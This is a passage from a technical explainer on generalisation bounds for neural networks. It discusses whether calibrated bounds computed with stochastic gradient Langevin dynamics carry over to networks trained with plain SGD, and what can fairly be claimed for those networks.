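| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 9.3% | 9.0% | 20.3% |

The SGD error was below the bound in all six cases, and below the SGLD error in five. The bound ranked the networks on each dataset less reliably for SGD than for SGLD, because SGD did about equally well with two and three hidden layers. Maurer and colleagues suggest that practitioners compute the calibrated bound with SGLD and apply it to a network trained with SGD, but say that this transfer needs further validation.

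The argument for applying the results to SGD is that SGD is the zero-temperature limit of SGLD. This limit is a problem because the KL divergence of a Gibbs distribution over continuous weights grows without bound as β increases. In the quadratic example with 100 weights, a thousandfold increase in β adds about 345 nats. SGD also does not sample from the zero-temperature Gibbs distribution, because minibatch noise remains when the injected noise is removed.

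The six cases are also easy, because all have clean labels and SGD usually did better than SGLD, so a bound that held for SGLD was likely to hold for SGD. A harder test would use data with misleading examples, such as the synthetic task of Zambon and colleagues, where cooling the sampler too far made it overfit.

### What one may claim for a network trained with SGD

Putting B/η into a Langevin bound justifies, at most, a prediction that among otherwise similar runs, those with a larger η/B or smaller gradients near convergence are likely to have smaller generalisation gaps. This ranking can then be checked on the data at hand. Neither the bound's numerical value nor its confidence level carries over to SGD.

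Virtual-noise theorems hold for SGD itself, without any assumption about a temperature or a stationary distribution. They bound the generalisation gap averaged over training sets and runs, so they give no confidence level for a single trained network. The bounds also depend on gradients and curvatures of the true loss, and anyone with enough held-out data to estimate those can bound the network's error directly. For example, with 10,000 held-out images not used in training or model selection, the true error exceeds the measured error by more than 1.5 percentage points with probability at most 1%.

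For small image classifiers with clean labels, the calibrated SGLD bound has been above the SGD error in every case reported so far. This supports an empirical forecast that SGD error will also fall below the bound on similar problems. A PAC-Bayes guarantee based on the Gibbs distribution requires deploying the noisy network, which usually has higher test error.
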